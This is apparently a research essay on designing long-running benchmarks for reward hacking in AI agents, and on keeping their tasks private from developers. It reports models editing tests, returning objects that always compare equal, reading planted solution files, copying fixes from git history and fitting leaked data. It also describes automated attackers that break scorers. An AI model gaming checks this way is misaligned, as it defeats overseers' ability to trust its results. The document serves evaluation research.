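Researchers have built tests around known exploit opportunities in several ways. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. Roth and colleagues planted exploits in text games. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) hides statistical shortcuts in data. The rough formula for the hack rate helps to compare these tests. It multiplies the chance that honest work fails, the chance that the model then finds an exploit, and the chance that it uses the exploit it found.

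| Construction | Does honest work fall short? | Does the model find an exploit? | What counts as a hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tests | Always | Not measured, and can rise | Any pass |
| Exploits planted in games | Less often as models improve | Depends on where the designers put it | An automatic flag |
| Shortcuts planted in data | Always, on the public score | Not measured | A judge's verdict, informed by a hidden test |

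### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* uses a language model to change the tests in two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that they contradict the specification. A one-off change alters a single expected value. For example, the test expects f(2) to be 5 when the specification implies 4. A conflicting change keeps the correct check and adds the wrong one, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5. The model being tested is told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. Any pass is a hack, because a model that follows these instructions will fail the changed tests.

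Some of the changed tests were still possible to pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini ran each changed SWE-bench test against the known fix and against code with no fix, both of which should fail. They removed the 8.8% of one-off changes and 3.4% of conflicting changes where either one passed.

The main advantage for a long series is that a model can't lower its hack rate by becoming a better programmer. The score also needs no judge, which matters because language models that read transcripts from the SWE-bench tasks caught only 42–65% of the cheating. Counting every pass also picks up exploits that the designers never thought of.

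But this last advantage also means the rate can drift between model generations. GPT-5 and o3 used four kinds of cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, each in more than 14% of their successful hacks. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for over 79% of their successful hacks. Since failed attempts to cheat don't count, a later model could score higher because it knows more methods or carries them out more reliably, even if it is no more willing to cheat.

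A pass may also come from a misunderstanding. Programmers often encounter faulty tests, so a model may believe it is repairing one, or that the test is right and the specification is out of date. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. This drop is evidence of misunderstanding, because a model intent on cheating would probably have changed less.

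Misunderstanding explains less of the cheating on SWE-bench. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks even with the strict wording, compared with 66% with a looser one. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave it a phrase to submit if it thought a task needed a human, its rate fell to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Without that option, the harness kept prompting for another submission, and an honest model had nothing acceptable to submit. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

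Some of the hacks are hard to see as repairs. In several runs, the program returned an object that compared as equal to whatever the test expected, or counted the test's calls so that it could return two different results for the same input.

A maintainer can rule out most innocent explanations by combining three of these variations. A model that follows the tests over the specification can satisfy a one-off change in good faith, but it can't satisfy two contradictory checks that way. If the harness restores the tests before scoring, a well-meant edit to them doesn't produce a pass either. An option to ask for a human lets a model finish without cheating. However, hack rates will start lower with this combination, which leaves less room to see them fall.

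### Exploits planted in games

Roth and colleagues' Hack-Verifiable Environments aim for exploits that software can detect with certainty. The construction has five steps.

1. Take a base environment, such as the word game Wordle. Formally it is a set of observations *O*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for what happens next and a reward *R*.
2. Put a wrapper around it, a layer of software that handles every action the model takes. Here the wrapper is a simulated file system, so the model can list, read and write files as well as make moves. The reward stays the same.
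3. Choose the hack set *H*, the list of exploits to plant. Roth and colleagues use four: a hidden file with the solution, a bug in the game's source code, a file with the opponent's private instructions, and a file that lets the model insert text into what the opponent sees.
4. Write a flag function *h* for each exploit. It takes the current observation and the model's action, and returns 1 if the action uses the exploit and 0 if it doesn't.
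5. Record for each game whether any flag returned 1 and whether the model won.

The last step gives the hack rate and the hack-free win rate, which is the share of games without hacking that the model wins. o3, for example, won 74% of its hack-free games in the set with hidden solution files. The hack-free win rate probably overstates the honest ability that the formula needs, because models hack more when the game is hard.

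Suppose a model plays 100 games and can win 60 of them honestly. It wins those 60, hacks in 30 of the others and loses the remaining 10. Its win rate in the games where it didn't hack is 60 out of 70, or 86%, which overstates the 60% it can win honestly. Running the same games without the planted exploits avoids this error.

Models tend to hack more on harder games, which can also affect the results of a frozen test. The same games are easier for each new generation, so the hack rate can fall for that reason alone.

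Session length has to stay fixed as well. In sessions of ten Wordle games with a continuous memory, models often played several games before they found the solution file. After hacking once, they almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues count a session as a hack if any game in it contains one, so longer sessions would raise the hacking rate even if the model hadn't changed.

### Telling discovery apart from use

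One of Roth and colleagues' smaller experiments comes close to measuring propensity directly. They set six levels of difficulty for accessing Wordle's solution file. At level 0, the instructions give the file's location. At level 1, the model has to list the contents of its home folder. At level 5, the file is encrypted and buried among decoys. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-plus hacked in every run at level 0 and in none at any higher level.

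The main ranking uses level 2, where Kimi K2.5 has a hack rate of 1.8% on games with a hidden solution, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi opened the solution file every time it knew where to look, so its low score doesn't show restraint. A later Kimi model that explored its folders more thoroughly could go from near zero to a very high rate without being any more willing to hack. Level 0 may overstate willingness to hack, though, because a model could take the mention of the file as permission to read it.

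Logging can also separate discovering an exploit from using it. Every action already passes through the wrapper, so it can record when the file's name first appears on the model's screen, when the model opens the file, and when it submits the answer. For a bug in the source code, reading the code counts as discovery and exploiting the bug as use.

| Model | Runs | Exploit seen | Exploit used | Hack rate | Used once seen |
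|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 200 | 40 | 30 | 15% | 75% |
| Newer | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20% | 25% |

The newer model has the higher hack rate, but it used only one in four of the exploits it saw, while the older model used three in four. The last column still needs separate figures for games the model could have won honestly.

The column can also mislead if models search for exploits only when they are already inclined to cheat. Nearly every discovery would then lead to use, and the column would overstate the model's general willingness to cheat. A set of tasks that shows every model the exploit, without inviting the model to use it, avoids this problem. CheatBench's planted clues work in a similar way.

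The log should also record opening a file separately from using its contents. Roth and colleagues' flag for the solution file returns 1 as soon as the model opens it, and they acknowledge that some models may do so out of curiosity. The Wordle instructions don't forbid reading other files. If later models routinely read every file before they start work, the flag will count more hacking even if they ignore what they find.

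The method's wrapper also detects only the exploits on its list, and Roth and colleagues assume that the base environment has no bugs. That assumption is reasonable for a small word game but not for a large software project.

### Shortcuts in the data

BaitBench puts a tempting shortcut in the data. The agent gets a training set and a public test set, builds a model that predicts a target value, and tries to improve its score on the public test. Prasad and colleagues then score the same solution on a hidden test where the shortcut doesn't work.

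In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as a single device. Each target follows the equation

target = βᵀx + b + noise

where *x* is a row of 50 measured features, β is a set of weights that the agent can learn, and *b* is an offset that belongs to the device. The features contain no information about *b*. But the same devices appear in the training set and the public test, so the agent can estimate a device's offset by averaging its training targets. The hidden test contains only new devices, and there the averages are useless.

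In another task, the training set contains near-copies of each public test row with the same target, so the agent can look up the answer. In the last task, every label is set by a coin flip. An honest agent can exceed 50% accuracy only by luck, and a higher public score means that the agent has fitted the public labels.

This design keeps the incentive to cheat constant. However capable an agent is, it can't infer the offset from the features, so on the first two tasks the shortcut always earns a better public score than honest work. Maintainers can also generate fresh data for each new model without changing this opportunity, as long as they use the same equations. Prasad and colleagues generated fresh data this way for every repetition.

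Seven agents hacked in 57.1% of runs, based on the average of two language-model judges. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared devices, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, its rate was 46.8%. If a test series doesn't record whether agents attempted the work, readers could wrongly take a low hacking rate as a sign of honesty.

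Whether much of the 57.1% counts as hacking depends on what the agent should have understood. In half the runs, the agent was told only to get the best score, not whether its solution had to work on new devices. Averaging past results for each device is ordinary statistical practice if the same devices will come up again. The judges were also told to count a solution as hacking even if ordinary optimisation had produced the gap between public and hidden scores, so a verdict didn't require intent.

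In the other half of the runs, agents were explicitly warned against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources. The rate in these runs was 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning, and is the better measure of hacking. With the warning, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%.

In a further check, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of the runs that both judges called hacking. But awareness here includes describing the shortcut as a good strategy, which DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 77.9% of its hacking runs. It questioned whether the method was valid in only 1.1%.

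For a test series that runs for years, the gap between the public and hidden scores may be more useful than the judges' verdicts. On the tasks that require predicting a number, the median gap was 1.005 in runs labelled as hacking and 0.012 in the rest. The judge models were shown the hidden scores, so this difference doesn't prove that their labels are correct. It does suggest that a fixed cut-off for the gap could reproduce most of the labels, and the cut-off would stay the same when a judge model is retired.

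### Searching for unplanned opportunities before the freeze

Designers who plant exploits still have to look for unintended ones, which models will otherwise find one by one as they improve. An automated attacker can do much of this search before the test is frozen.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker, BenchJack. It first maps how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks. It then looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers the agent can access or a scorer that relies on output the agent can alter. Finally, it writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, using only information and actions available to a model during the test. BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

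Repairs often failed to last. One round of patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repeated rounds on those four brought the share below 10%, and two of them reached zero within three rounds. The other benchmarks had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. Wang and colleagues regard these as design choices that a patch can't undo, so designers need to separate the agent from the scorer before they build anything else.

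The hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues is designed to block exploits without also rejecting legitimate solutions. One language model, the hacker, tries to pass a task without solving it. Another, the fixer, changes the scoring code to block the exploit. A third, the solver, attempts the task without exploits, and the loop keeps the change only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds no more exploits or the budget runs out.

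When Zhong and colleagues tried to save money on KernelBench by replacing the solver with a single stored solution, the fixer blocked the standard way of submitting a routine, and no check caught the mistake. At several stages, including the last, the repaired scorer rejected every honest submission. Even with a real solver, repairs to 77 Terminal Bench tasks lowered the share of honest attempts that passed from 76.1% to 65.2%. An overly strict scorer makes honest work fail more often, which may itself push models towards hacking.

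The attackers in these studies are told to hack, so their success rates measure opportunity, not willingness. Opportunity is the right thing to measure before freezing a test. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well a weaker model's repairs hold up against a stronger attacker. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 5 then attacked them.

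| State of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks with the scoring code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Scorer moved to its own sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The repairs worked well against an attacker who had to guess how the scoring worked, but an attacker who could read the scoring code still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. Opus 5 does not find most of those weaknesses unaided, but a later model may be able to infer the scoring code from the task. The last column therefore roughly indicates how many unplanned opportunities remain for future generations. The success rate in that column was still falling slowly at the end, from 67.0% after ten rounds to 63.1%.

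Counts of hackable tasks also need careful comparison. In June 2026 Zhong and colleagues reported that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) in five benchmarks were hackable. Zeng and colleagues report 409 of 1,860 (22%), and the count for Terminal Bench 2.0 rises from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. These differences almost certainly reflect a recount rather than growth, because both papers describe the same three attacking models, 4,848 passing runs and 3,632 hacks.

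### Closing a route and closing a channel

After an audit lists the exploits to seal, the maintainers have to check that each seal works. Luo and colleagues distinguish a channel, the protected information an agent can reach, from a route, one way of reaching it. Their three repairs show how easily a maintainer can close a route and leave the channel open.

In a task from SWE-bench Pro, an agent had copied the published fix from the repository's history. The task's settings also named the commit that contained the fix, but the harness never used that line, so deleting it would have looked like a repair without changing anything. After the fix was removed from the history in the software image, the recorded exploit failed when Luo and colleagues replayed it, and new runs passed the task legitimately.

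In another benchmark, models had to reconstruct the description of an industrial robot, and three of them had found a description online, each on a different website. Blocking one address would have left the others available, so Luo and colleagues cut off all outside network access. In the new runs, no model found the description, but doing the task honestly also became much harder, and only one of the three models' nine attempts passed.

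The remaining case shows why replaying a recorded exploit isn't enough. A repair had blocked the route to a protected test through the repository's history, and the recorded exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy of the test remained elsewhere in the image, and one in seven new attempts read it. After the maintainers deleted the copy, no further run reached the test.

The procedure before a freeze is therefore to audit the tasks, seal each channel where the harness enforces it, replay the known exploits and then run fresh agents. If one run in seven would find a remaining route, eight runs would all miss it 29% of the time, because (6/7)⁸ = 0.29. It takes 20 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to the agents that took part. Luo and colleagues call this empirical channel closure, and they don't claim that the information is unreachable.

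### Counting planted and unplanned hacks separately

Some unplanned loopholes will surface after the test is frozen, even after a careful audit. Hamin and Edelman advise evaluators to close loopholes, which makes sense for comparing capabilities at one date. In a series that tracks reward hacking, closing a loophole changes the opportunities to exploit the test, and the next model's hacking rate may fall for that reason alone. If the maintainers leave the loophole open, each generation may exploit it more, and the series will partly measure how quickly knowledge of the exploit, or the skill to find it, spreads.

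Counting the two kinds of hack separately avoids choosing one of these errors for the whole test. The planted series includes only exploits from the original list, which the maintainers never repair, and is the one to use for judging whether models have become more willing to cheat. The unplanned series includes any other exploits the judges find, and it shows what newer models can discover. When a new exploit appears, the maintainers can search stored transcripts for it, as CAISI did, to see whether earlier models had already used it. If they seal it, they need to run the old and new versions of the test on the same models to measure the effect.

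The two series still affect each other, because a model that takes an unplanned route may never reach the planted one. Suppose one generation uses planted exploits in 30 of 100 runs and has no unplanned hacks. The next uses planted exploits in 20 runs and unplanned ones in 25 others. The planted rate has fallen by a third, but the total hacking rate has risen from 30% to 45%. If the unplanned route had been closed, the newer model might have used a planted exploit in none of those 25 runs, all of them, or some number in between, so its planted rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 45%.

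The width of that range equals the unplanned rate, so the maintainers can write down a rule before the first measurement. While unplanned hacks are rarer than the smallest change the test is meant to detect, the maintainers can leave the route open until the next edition. Once the unplanned rate passes that level, they should seal the route, because the planted series can no longer be used to detect changes that small.

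## Keeping the tasks private while testing other companies' models

A closed model, such as GPT-6 Astra, runs on its developer's servers, so anyone else who tests it has to send the tasks there. In a test of an agent, the harness also sends every file the model opens and every error message it gets. By the end of a run, the developer's machines have processed much of the task, including the planted exploit if the model found it. A fixed test uses the same tasks for every new model, so each measurement exposes them to a company that could train on them.

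### What can leak

Three things can leak from a test of reward hacking: the task text, the transcripts and the kind of exploit.

The task text includes the instructions, the files and the expected answers. A model trained on Thaman's log task, for example, might know the right trace IDs or where the grader's metadata file is.

The transcripts contain much of the task text and show which shortcuts the model tried and whether they worked. A developer could pick out the runs in which the model opened the metadata file and train its next model not to open it. Evaluators can also leak transcripts by publishing them as evidence.

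A developer can train its model not to use a general kind of exploit, such as reading a bug's fix from a repository's git history, without seeing any of the test's tasks. It can learn of the trick from a paper, build thousands of its own repositories with a fix in the history, and penalise every run that looks there. Planted opportunities are especially easy to copy because they come with an automatic check for their use, and a developer can use the same kind of check in training.

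Something similar may have happened to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. These tests measure reasoning, not reward hacking, but their private tasks face the same risks. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a model can generate new puzzles in the style of a test, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of examples. The Foundation believes that developers trained on the first two versions in this way, whether deliberately or not. It cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour numbering of ARC puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show that private puzzles leaked, because the public ones use the same format.

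The evidence for the third version is weaker. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from a previous record of 7.8%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the test's format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on that genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated regression and that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what Anthropic trained on, and they would have the same problem if a model's hack rate suddenly fell.

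Training a model against a kind of exploit can benefit its users, for example if it stops looking up fixes in git history wherever it works. But a model that leaves git history alone may still cheat in other kinds of work, as GPT-6 Astra did on CheatBench. A private pool therefore needs some unpublished kinds of exploit as well as unpublished tasks. The Foundation did something comparable in ARC-AGI-3, where the private environments share few mechanics with the public ones.

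### Writing tasks from unpublished material

The most direct way to protect the task text is to start with material that has never been online. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark of 1,865 tasks, 276 of which use private code from 18 start-ups. The other 1,589 come from public repositories with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. Scale regards these licences as a legal deterrent to training on the code.

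Scale has published 731 of the tasks from public repositories and held out the other 858 for future analysis. Holding them out hides which bugs Scale chose, but the code and its fixes are still online. A model may remember a fix from training, or look it up during the test if it has internet access.

The start-ups' code gives better protection, but it also removes a way to cheat, because a model can't find a fix online if nobody has published it. A hack rate on those 276 tasks would therefore not be comparable with the rates that Luo and colleagues found on the public ones. Scale found that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the start-ups' tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%. Scale takes the lower figures as a more realistic measure of how well models generalise, although the start-ups' code may simply be harder to work on.

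This material is hard to get because the maintainers need partners who will share it. The partners may also refuse to let anyone publish the tasks later, which makes old results harder to check. Generating fresh data for every run, as Prasad and colleagues did, is easier and protects the task text, but the exploit stays the same.

### Splitting the pool

Maintainers can limit the damage from a leak by dividing the tasks into public, semi-private and sealed parts. The public tasks show outsiders how the test works, and developers may well train on them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI said it had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of one public training set. Maintainers send the semi-private tasks to developers' servers for regular measurements and use the sealed tasks as rarely as they can.

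Existing benchmarks divide their tasks in different ways. The table includes FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its current counts come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| Benchmark | Public tasks | Private tasks | Use of the private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | 110 | 55 for testing models on outside servers, 55 for a competition |
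| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 1,134 | 276 with a published leaderboard, 858 held out for later analysis |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 326 | Most published scores; OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark |

Under its current testing policy, ARC Prize takes closed models' official scores from the semi-private set. It acknowledges that these tasks may leak over time, which is partly why it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. A test series on reward hacking can't replace all its tasks that often without losing the comparison between model generations.

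ARC Prize guards the fully private set more closely and uses it for a competition between open-source entries. In the 2025 competition, the live leaderboard showed scores on the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize (2025) planned to report results on the private tasks only once, after entries closed, so entrants couldn't keep adjusting their software to score better on those tasks.

Splitting the pool makes each measurement less precise. If a model hacks on 20% of 110 tasks, with one run each, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 55 tasks, it is about 11. More runs per task would help a little, but they wouldn't make up for the smaller variety of tasks.

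### The dispute over FrontierMath

A test set can be hidden from the public but visible to one of the companies it tests. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and owns them. OpenAI can see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch was still finalising the holdout set at the time of publication.

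Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about OpenAI's role. Under its contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose that role publicly, and it received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted mistakes and said Epoch should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership.

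In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Epoch's understanding was that OpenAI treated them as held out. That understanding may well be correct, but outsiders can't check a verbal agreement. OpenAI could also have used the problems without training on them, for example to choose between versions of a model.

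Withholding the solutions protects a mathematics test reasonably well, because the model still has to find the answers. It would protect a reward hacking test much less, because the task's files contain the planted exploit. A developer that can read those files can train its model to avoid the exploit, even without the correct answer to the task.

### Agreements not to keep the data

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the developer doesn't store the prompts or the model's outputs after processing them, so task texts and transcripts don't accumulate on its servers. The agreement doesn't keep secret the kind of exploit the tasks test for, which the developer can learn from a publication. The evaluator also usually has to trust the developer to keep its promise.

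ARC Prize requires such an agreement from every provider it tests. This became a problem in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required 30 days' retention of prompts and outputs, even for business customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 rather than expose its private tasks.

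ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, now lists scores for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not on ARC-AGI-3. It lists scores on all three for Fable 5.2, from November, but gives no reason for the change. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic now offers some customers zero retention for a limited time, but only for their "own internal business applications", which may not include a public benchmark. Anthropic is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a different approach, which sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without requiring it to retain customers' data.

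Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. By default, its staff can't read the conversations it retains. But if an automated system flags a conversation, approved reviewers may read it and Anthropic may keep it for more than 30 days. Tests of reward hacking may trigger these flags more often than ordinary use, because a model that tampers with a scorer or gets round access controls can look like an attacker. Anthropic might therefore keep the transcripts that matter most to the test the longest.

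Maintainers who insist on zero retention may have to leave a model generation out of the series, but accepting retention exposes their tasks to the developer. A reasonable compromise is to run only the semi-private part when the developer retains data, and to save the sealed part until the developer offers better terms.

### Secure environments and blocked networks

The evaluator could also run the tasks in a secure environment inside the developer's data centre, where the developer's staff can't read the traffic, storage or logs. This keeps the task text and transcripts out of the company's ordinary systems and avoids moving the model. But the developer still owns the building and the hardware, so someone has to verify that the environment is secure. The evaluator also has to run the same harness there as everywhere else, or the new setting may change the hack rate.

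Alternatively, a neutral party could host both the tasks and the model. ARC Prize's competition does something similar by running open-source entries on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests. Developers of closed models would risk much more, because they would have to hand over the model itself. The maintainers can avoid the problem for models with openly available weights by running them on their own machines.

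The maintainers also need to block the agent's network access. Otherwise a stuck agent may paste part of a task into a search engine or upload a file to an outside service. ARC Prize doesn't enable web search in its tests because searches could leak semi-private tasks. Blocking access on the evaluator's side may not be enough, since the ARC-AGI-3 paper notes that a model could be using its own tools behind the developer's interface. The agreement with the developer should rule out such tools.

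Blocking the internet prevents models from looking up answers there. If the maintainers want to measure this kind of hacking, they can build a small imitation of the internet that contains the forbidden answer. The imitation has to stay the same for every model generation and be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

### Canary strings and unpublished transcripts

A canary string is a unique random marker that benchmark authors put in every file of a benchmark. Developers can search their training data for the marker and remove any document that contains it. Adding the marker takes almost no effort, and it helps when someone accidentally posts a task online. It works only if developers filter their data, and it fails if someone copies or paraphrases the task without the marker.

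Canary strings are a problem in tests of behaviour because they often come with a sentence stating that the file is benchmark data, which reveals the test to any model that reads it. Leaving the string out of the files that the agent can open avoids this, but then the transcripts on the developer's servers won't contain it either. The maintainers could instead use a random string that looks like an ordinary build number and disclose it to developers' data-filtering teams. But a dishonest developer could use the string to find the tasks, so this only works with developers that the maintainers trust.

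The maintainers can also publish hack rates without the transcripts. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) similarly gives only overall scores for the semi-private sets but lists passes and failures for individual public tasks. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores from the semi-private set and links to replays of runs on the public set.

Withholding transcripts is a bigger problem for a test of reward hacking than for a test of puzzle solving, because whether a run counts as a hack is often a matter of judgement, and readers can't assess that judgement from a percentage. The maintainers can publish transcripts from the public tasks, along with the judge's verdicts, so that readers can see how the judge applies the rules. For the sealed tasks, they should publish only the overall hack rate, because a table of rates by type of exploit would reveal which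 types those tasks contain.

### An exposure budget

No protection is complete, so the maintainers should limit how often they use each part of the pool. If each task has a probability *p* of leaking into training every time they send it to a developer's servers, the expected share of tasks still intact after *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented *p* of 1%, that share is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, after 40 exposures. Nobody outside the developers is in a good position to measure the real *p*.

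A leak of this size could make models seem to hack less than they do. Suppose they hack on 30% of the intact tasks but never on the leaked ones, because training has taught them to avoid those exploits. The measured hack rate would then be 0.67 × 30%, or about 20%. The rate would seem to have fallen by a third, even though the models hacked just as often as before on tasks they hadn't seen.

Suppose the 40 exposures come from four developers with ten releases each, and only two of each developer's releases are major generations. If the maintainers run the sealed part once per major generation, it has only 8 exposures. At a 1% risk per exposure, 92% of its tasks stay intact and the measured hack rate is 27.7%, much closer to the true 30%.

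| Chance of a leak per exposure | Intact after 40 exposures | Intact after 8 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 67% | 92% |
| 5% | 13% | 66% |

Forty exposures is a small number for a popular benchmark. ARC Prize's list has 38 entries dated between 9 June and 20 November 2026. All of them have an ARC-AGI-2 score, and some cover more than one model. At that pace, a test would have about 170 exposures in two years. With a 1% risk each time, only 18% of its tasks would be intact.

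The formula assumes that tasks leak independently of one another, which is probably too simple. If a developer's logs end up in training data, the whole pool may leak at once. In that case, 67% is the chance that no tasks have leaked, and there is a one-in-three chance that all of them have. Repeated exposures to the same developer aren't independent either. If a developer stores everything from its first test and trains on it, later tests of its models add little harm. The number of developers may then matter more than the number of runs, and the 38 entries on ARC Prize's list come from 14 providers.

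Because the sealed part is used so rarely, it won't capture every change. If the hack rate fell sharply in a minor release, as Fable 5.1's violation rate did in Scale AI's audit, the maintainers would see the change only in the semi-private part and couldn't tell whether a leak had caused it. It is worth reserving one or two extra runs of the sealed part for sudden changes like this. Comparing the two parts is also one way to detect a leak.

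### How outsiders can check a secret test

The main objection to a private test is that outsiders can't check whether honest work can pass, whether the planted exploits work, or whether the judge counts innocent actions as hacks. FrontierMath shows that this concern is serious. In June 2026, about a year and a half after announcing the benchmark, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the benchmark. Public benchmarks contain errors too, but anyone can look for them. Such errors can distort the results of a reward hacking test because models cheat more when a faulty test rejects honest work, as they did on the ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*.

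An outside auditor could read the private tasks and a sample of the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement. ARC Prize has a panel of three academics who review its scoring methods and data security, but they don't review every result. An auditor of a hacking test would also need to judge some of the runs independently. The maintainers need the right to show the auditor the tasks. Epoch can't share the problems that OpenAI commissioned without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI, a company under test, could block an audit.

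The maintainers can also publish sample tasks, but these help only if they resemble the private ones. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public environments as easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. This may be because different environments are difficult for newer models, but outsiders can't check without access to the semi-private environments. In a test of reward hacking, samples that more closely resemble the private tasks also reveal more about the exploits those tasks contain.

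Publishing retired tasks gives outsiders a fuller check. If the maintainers replace a tenth of the pool each year, they can release the old tasks with the transcripts and verdicts, and anyone can judge the runs again. This check comes late, and it reveals the kinds of exploit in those tasks. The maintainers therefore shouldn't publish tasks with one kind of exploit while the remaining tasks still rely on it.

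Outsiders also need to know that the released tasks are the ones the maintainers used. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file, can help. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, and it is practically impossible to construct another file with the same hash. The maintainers publish each task's hash before the first measurement. When they later release a task, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one.

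Publishing a separate hash for each task is better than publishing one for the whole pool, which could be checked only after every task was public. Each file should include a long random number, which the maintainers keep secret until they release the task. Without it, someone who had guessed or obtained a task's text could use the hash to confirm that the task was in the pool. The hashes should also cover the scoring code and the list of planted exploits, since changing either could change the hack rate. After each measurement, the maintainers can publish hashes of the transcripts in the same way.

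Hashes show that nobody has altered the files since the maintainers published the hashes, but not that the tasks were fair or that no developer had already seen them.

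## Checking whether a model has seen or recognises the test

Leakage and evaluation awareness can both make a fixed test show less reward hacking even when a model behaves no better in ordinary use. Maintainers can address leakage by replacing the leaked tasks, but a model that is good at recognising tests will probably recognise the replacements too.

### A leak that OpenAI found late

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. Developers then reported scores on it with most major releases. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained that the company had stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models had trained on some of the tasks and their fixes.

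The first signs came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting), GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software it was fixing, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

This showed that the model had learned Django's history, but not that it had seen the benchmark. OpenAI therefore ran a wider check on GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, tests and original human fix. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to try to get details of the task from the other model. It could vary its instructions and write the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task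 the reply contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

All three models reproduced fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash returned parts of the description and the fix word for word when given only a task's ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the descriptions left out. These examples show that the benchmark had leaked, but not how many of the 500 tasks were affected.

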